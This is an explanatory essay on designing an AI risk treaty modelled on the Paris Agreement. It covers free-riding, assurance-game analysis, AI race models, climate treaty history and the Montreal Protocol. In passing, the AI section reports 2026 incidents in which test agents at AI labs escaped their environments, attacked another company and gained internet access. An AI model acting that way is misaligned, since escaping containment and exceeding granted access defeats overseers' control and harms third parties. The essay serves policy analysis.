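# An AI risk treaty modelled on the Paris Agreement, and the free-rider problem it would have to solve

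## The free-rider problem, in climate and in AI

The Paris Agreement of 2015 is a climate treaty under which nearly every state sets its own target for limiting greenhouse-gas emissions, reports on its progress and submits a new target every five years. Several writers and research institutes have proposed a similar treaty to govern the risks of advanced AI, with broad membership, national pledges and regular review. Any such treaty would face the free-rider problem, which economists know well from climate policy. A state that cuts its emissions bears the whole cost of the cuts, while every state benefits, including those that cut nothing. A state that held back its own AI developers would likewise bear the burden of making other states safer, and its rivals might use the time to overtake it.

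A free rider is a state that benefits from others' restraint without restraining itself. Free riding is the usual result of a collective-action problem, in which each party does best by not contributing, even though all would be better off if all contributed. Emissions fit that description closely. AI risk fits it only under some assumptions, most importantly about how likely the parties think a catastrophe is.

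### Why one state cannot remove the risk

Misuse is the most familiar danger that crosses borders. A model that can find and exploit flaws in software can help an attacker in any country, and if its developer has published the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), anyone with enough hardware can run it. Constantin (2026) points out in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it.

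AI accidents can also cross borders. In the summer of 2026, AI agents under test at OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI tightened its test environment, but its agents escaped again in September. Both companies have American offices, but an agent with internet access can reach a server in Lyon as easily as one in Ohio.

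The gravest possibility is that people lose the ability to correct or stop an AI system. Most writers who worry about this are thinking of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. If people lost control of an AI system, a country would not be protected just because the data centre was abroad.

A government can regulate little beyond the laboratories on its own territory. To show how many actors a careful state would have to worry about, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on human-level AI in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Far fewer actors could build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Chatham House, the British institute for international affairs, describes the leading developers, chip designers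 and cloud companies as overwhelmingly concentrated in the United States and China. Small groups cooperate more easily than large ones, but the two states whose restraint matters also have the most to give up.

### Public goods

Economists define a public good by two properties: nobody can exclude others from enjoying it, and one person's enjoyment leaves no less for the rest. A stable climate and the absence of an AI catastrophe both have these properties. If the world avoids an AI catastrophe, every country benefits, whether or not it helped prevent one.

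*The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), by the American economist Mancur Olson, gives the classic account of why groups supply too little of such goods. Olson argued that a common interest does not give individual members sufficient reason to contribute, contrary to the usual assumption that groups act on their common interests. In a large group, one member's contribution makes little difference to the total, and the member benefits from what the others supply anyway. Olson described two exceptions. One member may value the good so highly that it provides the whole supply alone, and the smaller members then benefit without contributing. Or the group can attach a private reward or penalty to contributing, which Olson called a selective incentive. Examples are a trade union selling cheap insurance to its members and a treaty restricting trade with states outside it.

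Governments can solve the problem at home by taxing people, but no authority can tax states or force them to join a treaty. A state that has joined can usually withdraw, so any agreement depends on its members' own interest in staying.

### An agreement that holds by itself

Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, asked how much a treaty could achieve if it had to be self-enforcing, meaning that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining, given what the others do. Barrett's models are more elaborate, but a simple numerical example shows the mechanism.

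Suppose ten states share the atmosphere. Each can pay 3.5 to cut its emissions, and each cut gives all ten states, including the one that pays, a benefit of 1 each. A state acting alone pays 3.5 to get 1 and loses 2.5, so without an agreement no state cuts. If all ten cut, each pays 3.5 and receives 10, for a net gain of 6.5. Now suppose some of the states form an agreement, and its members decide together whether to cut.

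| States that cut | Net gain of each state that cuts | Gain of each state that does not |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | −2.5 | 1 |
| 3 | −0.5 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 5 |
| 9 | 5.5 | 9 |
| 10 | 6.5 | – |

The agreement settles at four members. If one left, the remaining three would each receive 3 from cutting and spend 3.5, so they would stop. The agreement would collapse, and the state that left would get 0 instead of the 0.5 it gets as a member, so no member leaves. A fifth state would earn 1.5 by joining, but it already earns 4 outside because the four members will go on cutting without it. It therefore stays out, as does every other outsider.

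An agreement among all ten states fails for the same reason. A state that left would still benefit from the other nine states' cuts without making its own, and would earn 9 instead of the 6.5 it would earn by staying. The remaining members have the same incentive to leave until only four are left, when one more departure would make the whole agreement collapse.

Even with only four members, the agreement gives the ten states a total gain of 26 (four times 0.5, plus six times 4), which is 40% of the 65 they would gain if all took part. With a hundred states and the same costs and benefits, the agreement still has four members, but the total gain is 386 out of a possible 9,650, or 4%. This simple example matches the conclusion Barrett drew from the full models, that when many countries share a resource, agreements can do little to improve on what states would do without them.

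Broad membership is easy to get when states gain little from a treaty. If the cost of a cut rises to 9.5 in the ten-state example, all ten states belong to the stable agreement, since even nine would lose by cutting, but each gains just 0.5. A long list of signatories is therefore weak evidence that a treaty is changing what its members do. This applies directly to an agreement such as Paris, where each state writes its own pledge.

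Not everyone is this pessimistic. Game theorists have known for decades that patient players who interact repeatedly can sustain cooperation if each expects a defection to end it. Chander and Tulkens (2006), in *Cooperation, Stability and Self-Enforcement in International Environmental Agreements*, discuss two rival ideas of stability, which differ in what the remaining members do when one leaves. The table above assumes that they keep cutting emissions as long as doing so still benefits them. The rival assumption is that the whole agreement dissolves. A state's payoff then falls from 6.5 to 0 if it leaves the group of ten, so no state leaves.

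The threat may not be credible. After one member leaves, the other nine can earn 5.5 each by carrying on, or nothing by dissolving the agreement in protest, so they would have every reason to forgive the defector and continue. Barrett's second model, which covered repeated play and ruled out punishments that members would prefer to renegotiate when the time came, led to the same pessimistic conclusion. Treaties have done better where members could punish an outsider without hurting themselves much, as trade penalties allow.

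### When the danger changes the game

With emissions, a state's temptation to free-ride is the same whatever other states do. It loses 2.5 by cutting, whether all of them cut or none do. AI risk can be different, because a state that races to build dangerous AI may be harmed by its own racing.

Suppose that racing gains a state 5, in money or military advantage, and that a catastrophe would cost every state 100. Suppose also that the catastrophe has probability *p* as soon as anyone races, and that further racers do not change it. A state then faces these expected results:

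| | No rival races | At least one rival races |
|---|---|---|
| The state restrains itself | 0 | −100*p* |
| The state races | 5 − 100*p* | 5 − 100*p* |

A state expects to gain from racing alone only if *p* is below 5%. At 2%, it expects 5 minus 2, a gain of 3, and it races whatever its rivals do. At 10%, it expects a loss of 5, so it does best to hold back if the others do, and an agreement of universal restraint is stable without any penalty.

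But in the right-hand column, where a rival races, the danger exists anyway, so a state gains nothing by holding back, not even safety. At *p* = 10%, it expects to lose 10 if it holds back but only 5 if it races as well. So above 5% there are two stable outcomes, one in which all states hold back and one in which all race, and every state prefers the first. Game theorists call this an assurance game, in which each party prefers to cooperate if it is confident that the others will.

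A state does best to hold back if it thinks the chance that all its rivals will hold back is at least 5% divided by *p*. It needs to be at least 83% sure that they will if *p* is 6%, 50% sure if *p* is 10%, and 25% sure if *p* is 20%. The number of rivals also matters. If each of nine rivals independently has a 90% chance of holding back, the chance that all nine do so is only 39%, and a state would need to put *p* at about 13% before restraint was its best choice.

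A treaty's task therefore depends on which side of the line *p* falls. Where *p* is low, the treaty has to change the payoffs, as a climate treaty does, by penalising racing or rewarding restraint. Where *p* is high, it has to give parties confidence that the others will comply, chiefly through verification, which lets them check.

The case below 5% is not yet a collective-action problem for the states that race. At 2%, if they all race, each of them gains 3, and only bystanders lose. With two racers and eight states that have no AI industry, the racers gain 6 in total and the others lose 16. Racing becomes a problem for the racers too if there are two rival states and the 5 that one gains by racing alone comes at the other's expense. If both race, these advantages cancel but the danger remains. At 2%, each state would still race whatever the other did, and both would end at −2, when they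 could have had 0 if neither raced. This is the prisoner's dilemma, the textbook collective-action problem for two parties. The dividing line for racing alone is still 5%.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, find this structure in the standard case for racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most cognitive work. On their reading, people who favour racing see the pace of AI development as a prisoner's dilemma in which each side does better by going faster, whatever its opponent does. The paper rejects this view, arguing that racing raises several kinds of risk, that its advocates may overestimate the benefits of winning, and that racing makes the opponent more likely to race. The tables above leave out this last effect because they treat the rivals' choice as fixed. If these arguments are right, racing is against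 a state's own interest, and the game is closer to an assurance game than a prisoner's dilemma.

### Disagreement about the odds

All of this assumed that the states agree on *p*, but they don't. Suppose one government puts it at 2% and its rival puts it at 20%. The first will race whatever the second does. The second would gladly hold back if the first did too, but it can see that the first will race, so it gets −20 if it holds back and −15 if it races. It therefore races, even though it believes there is a one in five chance of disaster. A single sceptical government is enough to produce that outcome. Even without one, both governments will race if each privately believes in 20% but suspects the other of believing in 2%.

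The kind of game therefore depends partly on what states believe about the risk, and they may believe different things. Chatham House lists this among the obstacles to governing AI, because agreements need shared basic assessments of risk and governments cannot yet agree even on which institutions should make them. A joint scientific body might do more here than it does for climate, because a shared finding that *p* was well above 5% would by itself remove the reason to race unilaterally.

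The 5% threshold comes from the invented numbers, and it rises with the size of the prize relative to the loss. A leader who expects AGI to give the winner an advantage that no rival could ever match might value winning at 50, which would move the threshold to 50%. Governments can therefore agree about the danger and still disagree about whether to race.

In principle, disagreement also leaves room for a bargain. The sceptical government expects to gain 3 if both race, while the worried one would be better off by 15 if neither did. The worried government could therefore pay the sceptical one any amount between 3 and 15 to stop, and both would consider themselves better off. The bargain would need verification, and it would give every government a motive to understate its worry.

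### If each racer adds to the risk

The assumption that a second racer adds no danger is convenient but probably too strong, because two laboratories working separately can each have an accident. At the opposite extreme, every racer adds the same amount of risk. Suppose there are ten states, and each one that races adds 2 percentage points to the probability of catastrophe. A state that races gains 5 and adds 2 to its own expected loss, so it races whatever the others do. It also adds 2 to the expected loss of each of the other nine. If all ten race, the risk is 20% and each expects a net loss of 15.

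This is the climate problem with different numbers. Restraint costs a state 5 and gives every state a benefit of 2. By the reasoning above, three states would form a stable agreement. Each would gain 1, and if one left, the other two would abandon restraint. A fourth state would get 3 by joining and 6 by staying out. Partial agreements do some good here, but free riding limits their size. If each racer added more than 5 points, no state would race, even without a treaty.

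Intermediate cases behave more like a tipping point. Suppose each racer independently has a 20% chance of causing the catastrophe. The first adds 20 points of risk, the second 16, and each later one less, because the disaster may already have happened without it. A state then does best to hold back if six or fewer others race, and to join in if seven or more do. Restraint can therefore survive a single defector, which it could not in the two-column table.

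### Total effort and the weakest link

Barrett's later book, *Why Cooperate?* (2007), draws a related distinction between public goods according to how individual contributions combine to produce them. Some depend on the total contribution. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it is emitted, so a cut by any state helps, and a large cut by one can make up for inaction by another. Others depend on the weakest link, and Barrett's example is the eradication of smallpox. As long as the disease circulated in one country, it could return to all the others, so success depended on stopping it in the last few places, ending with Somalia in 1977.

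Containing a dangerous technology is also a weakest-link problem. If nine out of ten capable states keep a hazardous model from spreading but the tenth lets anyone download it, the model is available worldwide. Nine states out of ten may therefore achieve no containment at all, whereas four out of ten could still make 40% of the possible emission cuts. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* connects this with what philosophers call the unilateralist's curse. Even well-meaning developers will disagree about what is safe, and if any one of them can go ahead alone, the least cautious decides for everyone.

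With a weakest-link good, each party's contribution is worth making provided the others make theirs, so the temptation to free-ride is weak and the problem is assuring each party that the others will contribute. The parties also have good reason to help a laggard, as rich countries did when they paid for vaccination in poor ones. But a single holdout can defeat the whole effort. A state without advanced chips or trained engineers can't be that holdout until someone gives it the technology, which suggests that an agreement on containment could have fewer members than a climate treaty but would have to include every state that has the technology.

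Developers' actions probably do not contribute to every AI risk in the same way. Laboratory accidents look additive, so each careful laboratory lowers the total risk. The risk from misuse of published weights depends on the most dangerous model anyone has released. One reckless developer might be enough to cause loss of control over a superintelligence, though the number of reckless developers trying to build one surely affects the odds. A single treaty would have to address all of these risks.

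### A model of the race itself

The discussion so far has assumed that a state either races or does not. *Racing to the precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, models how much competitors would cut corners on safety. Several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest value of capability minus safety wins. The winner's level of safety is also the probability that its AI causes no disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on the model, stresses that a disaster gives every team a payoff of 0, regardless of its starting position.

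A team that wins safely gets 1. A team that loses to a safe winner gets 1 minus a number called enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 values a rival's safe win as much as its own, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers it no better than a disaster.

When two teams know each other's capability exactly, the leader can take some precautions, but too many would let the other team overtake it. In equilibrium, where neither team gains by changing its choice, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With full enmity and a lead of 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster. The team behind takes no precautions, because that is its only chance of winning. The laboratory results in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) are consistent with this.

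More teams and more enmity raise the danger, as one might expect. The surprising result of *Racing to the precipice* is that information raises it too. When teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, each has to choose a level of safety that suits an average race. When they know everything, a team in a close race knows that it is close, and cuts its safety almost to nothing. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the model gives these probabilities of disaster:

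| | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know everybody's capability |
|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% |

This could complicate a treaty, because states in an assurance game need to know whether their rivals are holding back. That is partly different from the dangerous knowledge in the race model, which is how close rivals are to winning. An inspector who could confirm that no large training run was under way, without revealing anything about the quality of the models, would give states the information they need and withhold the dangerous part. In practice the two are hard to separate, because the size and purpose of a training run reveal a good deal about how far along a developer is.

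It would be a mistake to rely on the model's percentages, because it assumes that the race happens once, that capability is fixed from the start, and that no team can stop or make a deal. The model describes what happens after restraint has failed, and its most robust lesson is probably that a narrow lead is more dangerous than a wide one.

### What restraint costs a company

The players in these models are states or anonymous teams, but Chatham House observes that private companies make the most important decisions, at least outside China's state-directed laboratories. This complicates the free-rider problem, because a government that promises restraint does so on behalf of firms that compete with one another at home and abroad and know far more about their AI models than the government does. These firms are also the first to bear the burden of restraint.

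OpenAI bore some of that burden in 2026, when it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited access to the internet, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November. It had already halted part of its training for two weeks in the summer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports "great cost and delays to frontier research" from the new security measures, and estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing as the model use being monitored. At the end of November the company proposed safety rules for all leading laboratories, arguing that a laboratory that holds back alone can fall behind its competitors, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

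That is how a player in an assurance game reasons, and OpenAI had already written this reasoning into its own rules. Digital Watch's *OpenAI updates safety rules amid AI race* reported that a 2025 revision of the company's Preparedness Framework, its internal policy on dangerous capabilities, allows it to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without similar ones. But rivals cannot easily watch one another. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, the public did not learn that Anthropic, OpenAI's closest competitor, had also paused some of its training until Anthropic disclosed it. Companies also cannot simply agree to slow down together, because competition law may treat such an agreement as collusion. Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Tells OpenAI Staff Company May Slow Cutting-Edge AI Development* raised this obstacle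 when OpenAI's chief executive spoke of coordinating with other laboratories.

Moonshot, a Chinese developer, gave up some of its model's capability, whereas OpenAI had given up time. It removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released with published weights in autumn 2026. Constantin reports that on Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, the released model solved 81% of the tasks, while a version trained with that material solved 90.5%. A competing open model from DeepSeek, another Chinese company, solved 85.7%, so an attacker who wants the best free tool can download that one instead. Moonshot lowered its own model's score by 9.5 points, but this made the most capable openly available hacking model only 4.8 points weaker.

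## The Paris Agreement: how it works and what it has achieved

In May 1992 governments adopted the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), which nearly every state has joined. A framework convention is a treaty that sets aims, institutions and procedures and leaves detailed duties to later agreements. The UNFCCC's members meet every year at a Conference of the Parties, or COP. They accepted that all states share responsibility for the climate but that rich states, having caused most of the warming, should act first. The convention set rich states a non-binding aim of returning their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000, which the United States, Canada and Australia all missed by a wide margin.

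### Kyoto's binding targets

In the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, governments replaced that aim with legally binding targets. A protocol is a later agreement that adds specific duties to a framework convention. Thirty-seven industrial states and the European Union together agreed to cut emissions to about 5% below 1990 levels over 2008 to 2012. The EU promised a cut of 8%, the United States 7%, and Canada and Japan 6% each. China and India, as developing countries, had no targets.

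The United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol. In July 1997, before the Kyoto conference, the Senate voted 95 to 0 that the country should not sign a treaty that bound rich states but not developing ones. President Clinton signed the protocol but never sent it to the Senate, and President Bush rejected it in 2001. This almost prevented the protocol from entering into force, because its members had to include rich states responsible for 55% of all rich states' 1990 carbon dioxide emissions, and the United States alone accounted for 36%. Without the United States, the threshold could not be met unless Russia, with 17%, joined, and Russia did not ratify until late 2004.

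Canada did join Kyoto, with a target of 6% below its 1990 emissions, but by the end of the 2000s its emissions were about 17% above that year's level. It gave notice of withdrawal in December 2011 and left a year later, about two weeks before the end of the period whose target it was going to miss. As a penalty, Kyoto required a state that exceeded its target to make up the excess in the next period, plus another 30%. But states still had to negotiate the next period's targets, so a government that expected the penalty could hold out for a looser target, refuse to take one, or leave.

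Japan, Russia and New Zealand took no targets for the second period, 2013 to 2020, and the states that did produced only about 15% of the world's emissions. Ratification was so slow that those targets did not enter into force until 31 December 2020, the day they expired. All the members that kept their first-period targets met them, some by buying emission credits from abroad. Worldwide, though, emissions grew by an average of 1.7% a year between 1990 and 2015, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), an article on the latest figures from the UN Environment Programme.

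Governments failed to agree on a successor at Copenhagen in 2009, but many wrote down what they were willing to do, and those lists became the model for Paris. China and India could accept targets they had written themselves, which answered the Senate's old complaint about one-sided duties. An American president could also join without the two-thirds Senate vote that a treaty needs, as long as the agreement put no new binding limit on American emissions. That condition nearly prevented the deal on its last day in December 2015, when American negotiators found the word "shall" in a sentence about rich states' targets, where the final text has "should".

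### The articles

The UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement* aims to hold warming "well below" 2°C above pre-industrial levels and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. Under Article 4, each party must submit a national pledge (a "nationally determined contribution") every five years, and a public registry lists all the pledges. Each new pledge "will represent a progression" beyond the last and reflect the party's "highest possible ambition", but the party decides how high that is. A party may revise its pledge at any time with a view to strengthening it.

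Article 13 requires every party to regularly submit an inventory of its emissions and the information needed to track progress on its pledge. Independent experts review the reports and point out where they could improve, and each government then takes part in a session where other parties consider its progress. The article requires all this to happen in a "facilitative, non-intrusive, non-punitive manner, respectful of national sovereignty". Developing countries that lack the capacity get more latitude.

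Large-scale cheating would be hard to hide, even with non-confrontational reviewers. Governments calculate most of their carbon dioxide emissions by multiplying the fuel they burn by a standard factor, and that fuel also appears in customs records, company accounts and power statistics. Emissions from forests and farmland are harder to check. Rogelj (2026), a climate scientist at Imperial College London who co-wrote UNEP's annual report on emissions, describes land-use emissions as highly uncertain and prone to swing from year to year.

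Under Article 14, the parties take stock of their collective progress every five years. They held the first global stocktake in 2023 and will hold the next in 2028. Each stocktake is timed to come about two years before the next pledges are due, so that it can inform them. But a stocktake covers the world as a whole and does not single out governments whose pledges are too small.

Article 15 sets up a compliance committee of experts, which must be "non-adversarial and non-punitive". Under rules agreed in 2018, the committee can take up a case on its own initiative when a party fails to submit a pledge or a required report, but it may not examine whether the pledge is adequate. It can talk to the government, suggest an action plan or publish a finding, whereas the Kyoto Protocol's committee could cut a state's future emissions allowance.

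Under Article 21, the agreement would enter into force once 55 parties that together produced 55% of global emissions had joined. An early ratifier took on no duties until then, which gave governments some of the confidence they need in an assurance game. The United States and China joined together in September 2016, and the agreement entered into force on 4 November, less than a year after the Paris conference. The Kyoto Protocol had taken more than seven years. Now that the threshold has been met, the agreement stays in force even if large emitters leave, so nobody can keep a member in by threatening to dissolve it.

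Under Article 28, a party can leave by giving a year's notice once three years have passed since the agreement entered into force for that party. The agreement imposes no fine or trade penalty for leaving. Under Article 16, a state that has left can still attend meetings as an observer.

Poorer states have a reason to join because Article 9 obliges developed countries to provide them with money, though it names no sum. In 2009 rich states had promised to raise 100 billion dollars a year by 2020, and they passed that figure from 2022 onwards, according to UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft dated 16 November from COP31, the climate conference in Antalya, Türkiye. The money is a selective incentive in Olson's sense, but only for the states that receive it, not for the rich states that have to pay it.

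### What is binding

Lawyers distinguish an obligation of conduct, which is a duty to try, from an obligation of result, which is a duty to succeed. Nearly all the binding duties in the Paris Agreement concern conduct or procedure. A party must submit its pledge, report on it, account for its emissions and take part in the reviews. It must also pursue domestic measures "with the aim of achieving" the pledge. A party that pursues such measures but misses its target has not broken the agreement.

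In an advisory opinion of July 2025, the International Court of Justice narrowed governments' freedom somewhat. It found that states must use due diligence in both preparing and pursuing their pledges, and that the pledges together must be capable of limiting warming to 1.5°C. The opinion does not bind states, but national courts may well draw on it.

Governments have not always met even their procedural duties. The latest pledges, which set targets for 2035, were due in February 2025. By the end of September, only 60 parties had submitted or announced one, according to UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025, Key Messages* (2025). The COP31 draft puts the number at 163 by 9 November 2026, which leaves about thirty parties more than a year and a half late. Some parties had also not sent their first progress reports, due at the end of 2024, and negotiators encouraged them in the UNFCCC draft to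 do so as soon as possible.

### The United States leaves, returns and leaves again

President Trump announced on 1 June 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement. Because of the three-year rule, he could not give formal notice until 4 November 2019, and the withdrawal took effect on 4 November 2020, the day after he lost the presidential election. President Biden signed the papers to rejoin on his first day in office, 20 January 2021, and the country was a party again on 19 February. Trump returned to office in January 2025 and gave notice within a week. The three years had passed, so only the one-year notice period applied, and the United States left again on 27 January 2026.

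On 7 January 2026 Trump ordered the government to leave the 1992 convention as well. The convention also has a one-year notice period, so the United States remains a party until January 2027 at the earliest. Leaving would matter mostly to a future president who wanted to rejoin Paris, because only parties to the convention can join the agreement. Biden needed only a signature and a thirty-day wait to rejoin Paris, but a future president would first have to rejoin the convention. American lawyers disagree about whether the Senate's 1992 consent would still be valid or whether two-thirds of the Senate would have to approve the convention again.

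No other state followed the United States out of the agreement after 2017. Nicaragua and Syria, the last two states that had never signed, joined that autumn, and the other members of the G20 group of large economies declared the agreement irreversible. After Trump gave notice of a second withdrawal, most governments kept submitting pledges. China announced in September 2025 that it would cut its emissions to 7–10% below their peak by 2035. This was its first promise of an absolute cut, though it didn't say how high the peak would be.

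Staying in the Paris Agreement does not prove that a government is making an effort. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026), an independent assessment published in November, lists Canada and New Zealand, which both remain parties, with the United States among the countries rolling back their climate policies. When an agreement has no penalty for missing a target, a government can free-ride without leaving and avoid the bad press that leaving brings.

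### Ten years of results

UNEP's annual Emissions Gap Report compares states' pledges and policies with the temperature goal. The table combines figures from the last two reports with Climate Action Tracker's. The third row includes states' promises to reach net zero, which means removing as much greenhouse gas from the air as they emit.

| Warming expected by 2100 if | UNEP, 2025 report | UNEP, 2026 report | Climate Action Tracker, November 2026 |
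|---|---|---|---|
| current policies continue | 2.8°C | 2.8°C | 2.7°C |
| states meet their pledges for 2030 and 2035 | 2.3–2.5°C | 2.6°C | 2.6°C |
| states also keep their net-zero promises | 1.9°C | 2.1°C | 1.9°C |

The 2026 figures for pledges and policies come from Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026). The 2.1°C figure comes from Rogelj, who attributes the worse outlook mainly to American policy reversals. All of these numbers are rough; Climate Action Tracker's 2.7°C, for example, is the middle of a range from 2.2 to 3.4°C.

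UNEP's 2025 key messages put the warming predicted when the Paris Agreement was adopted at 3 to 3.5°C. Against that baseline, current policies have cut expected warming by 0.2 to 0.7°C, and the pledges would cut it by 0.4 to 0.9°C if states met them. The COP31 draft gives a more favourable comparison, from "more than 4 °C according to some projections" down to 2.6°C, because it uses a high estimate of the pre-Paris outlook and assumes that every government will now meet its pledges.

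Emissions have not fallen yet. They were 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent in 2025, about the same as in 2024, though Carbon Brief notes that average growth has slowed from 1.7% a year to 0.8% since 2016. Over the past decade, 63 countries cut their emissions by a total of 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 countries raised theirs by 7.2 billion, according to UNEP's summary, reproduced in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026).

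The same summary reports UNEP's conclusion that the world can no longer avoid overshooting 1.5°C. In the best scenario still possible, warming peaks at 1.7 to 1.8°C and returns to 1.5°C by 2100. That would require cutting emissions to 45% below 2025 levels by 2035. The pledges would cut them by only 11% to 15%, leaving a shortfall of 16 billion tonnes a year in 2035. The shortfall would have been 25 billion tonnes against the previous year's 1.5°C scenario, but Rogelj warns against reading the difference as progress. The gap is smaller because UNEP had to give up that scenario.

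The UN climate secretariat estimates a smaller cut than UNEP's 11–15%. It added up the pledges of 154 countries, which cover 71% of global emissions, and found that they would cut the world's emissions by 6% by 2035, or 9% if poorer countries also met the targets they had made conditional on outside help. Hürriyet Daily News' *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed* reports that the previous year's estimate was 10%, before the secretariat removed the American pledge and replaced its guesses about missing pledges with the actual pledges. Part of the difference from UNEP's figure comes from the starting year, because the secretariat measures from 2019, when emissions were lower than in 2025, so the same pledge amounts to a smaller percentage cut.

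### How much of this is due to the agreement

The Paris Agreement probably deserves only some of the credit for the fall in projected warming, though any estimate of its effect is partly guesswork because nobody can observe a world without it. Germany began guaranteeing high prices for solar power in 2000, Chinese manufacturers expanded to meet the demand, and the price of solar panels fell by roughly four-fifths between 2009 and 2015, before the agreement existed. UNEP reports that wind and solar have since grown faster than even the most optimistic forecasts. Part of the fall in projected warming therefore comes from correcting forecasts that would have been too pessimistic about solar power even without the agreement.

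Cheap clean energy also changes the free-rider problem. In the earlier ten-state example, cutting emissions cost a state more than the benefit it got from its own cut. If it cost less, every state would cut for its own sake and nobody would need a treaty. Something like this has happened with electricity in many countries. Climate Action Tracker reports that clean sources met all of the growth in the world's electricity demand in 2025. It also points to an incentive unrelated to the climate, because the closure of the Strait of Hormuz showed importers how expensive it can be to depend on oil and gas.

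But solar panels became cheap because governments paid for them when they were expensive, and European governments did so partly to meet their Kyoto targets. Climate treaties may therefore have influenced prices more than they directly influenced emissions. UNEP also finds evidence that climate policies reduce emissions, and it counts the spread of climate laws and institutions among the achievements of the decade since the Paris Agreement. Governments might have passed some of those laws anyway. The agreement probably sped up the change, but it is unlikely to account for most of it.

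Cleaner energy became cheaper as countries built more of it, which helped the Paris Agreement. An AI treaty could not rely on a similar effect, because states give up more by holding back AI as the models become more useful.

### Wide membership or demanding duties

What a treaty achieves depends on how many states join, how much they have to do and whether they do it. A 20% cut by states that produce 15% of emissions lowers the world total by 3%, and so does a 3% cut by everyone. Kyoto covered fewer states than Paris does but required more of them. The negotiators in 2015 knew this, and they bet that a wide agreement would become more demanding as governments made new rounds of pledges.

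The argument for that bet is that public targets change what companies expect. A carmaker planning a factory today has to guess what the rules will be in fifteen years. If every large market has published a target and promised to tighten it, the carmaker has reason to build electric cars, and once it has built the factory it will want governments to keep their promises. Voters and courts can use the pledges too. In 2021 Germany's constitutional court ruled that the country's climate law left too much of the burden to the years after 2030, drawing on the Paris temperature goal. Governments have to state their intentions in public and update them every five years for this to work, but no committee needs the power to punish them. Most governments have done both, even if late.

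Sceptics reply that countries joined Paris because it required little of them, as Barrett's models would predict. The pledges offer some support for this view. Many countries still need stronger policies to meet their targets, and Rogelj observes that those on track have typically set targets much weaker than the emissions levels they would reach on current trends. This is common enough that Climate Action Tracker has a rule to ignore any target weaker than a country's expected emissions and use the expected emissions instead.

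If pledges and peer pressure work slowly, each round of pledges should improve on the last. The round for 2035 was disappointing. Climate Action Tracker finds that it left expected warming under the 2030 and 2035 targets unchanged at 2.6°C, and that global climate action has essentially stalled for five years, with steps forward and backward cancelling out. Defenders of the agreement can argue that the backward steps would have been larger without it, and they may be right. The COP31 draft asks governments to revisit and strengthen their pledges before the 2028 stocktake, which they were already free to do.

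The evidence from the past five years favours the sceptics. Even so, pushing for a stricter treaty in 2015 would probably have produced another Kyoto, without the United States and with no limits on China or India. It is fairer to criticise the design of the ratchet. Article 4 compares each new pledge with the same country's previous one, so a government that starts with a modest target has an easier time for decades than one that starts with an ambitious target and has to beat it five years later.

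## The Montreal Protocol and climate clubs: trade penalties for states that stay out

The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 has the trade penalties that the Paris Agreement lacks. Governments agreed in it to limit chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that manufacturers then used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. CFCs destroy the ozone layer, which blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet light. An intact ozone layer is a public good, like a stable climate, so any state could have chosen to free-ride on the others' cuts.

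The Montreal Protocol began with 24 signatory states and the European Community, and it now has 198 parties, including every member of the United Nations. They have cut their use of ozone-depleting substances by about 99%. The encyclopedia article *Montreal Protocol* cites projections that the ozone layer will return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over much of the world and by 2066 over Antarctica.

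### Cuts, bans and money

The 1987 text required rich states to freeze their consumption of the main CFCs at the 1986 level, then cut it to 80% of that level from 1993 and 50% from 1998. In 1990 the parties decided to end consumption by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996. They could move this fast because the protocol lets them tighten the schedule for a listed chemical by a two-thirds vote if they can't reach consensus. The new schedule then binds every party after six months without national ratification, which Kyoto's second set of targets required.

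Adding a new chemical to the Montreal list still takes an amendment that each state must ratify. The consolidated text, *1987 Montreal Protocol* (1987), has a separate article for each family of chemicals. The latest article covers hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs in many uses. HFCs don't harm ozone, but they strongly warm the climate.

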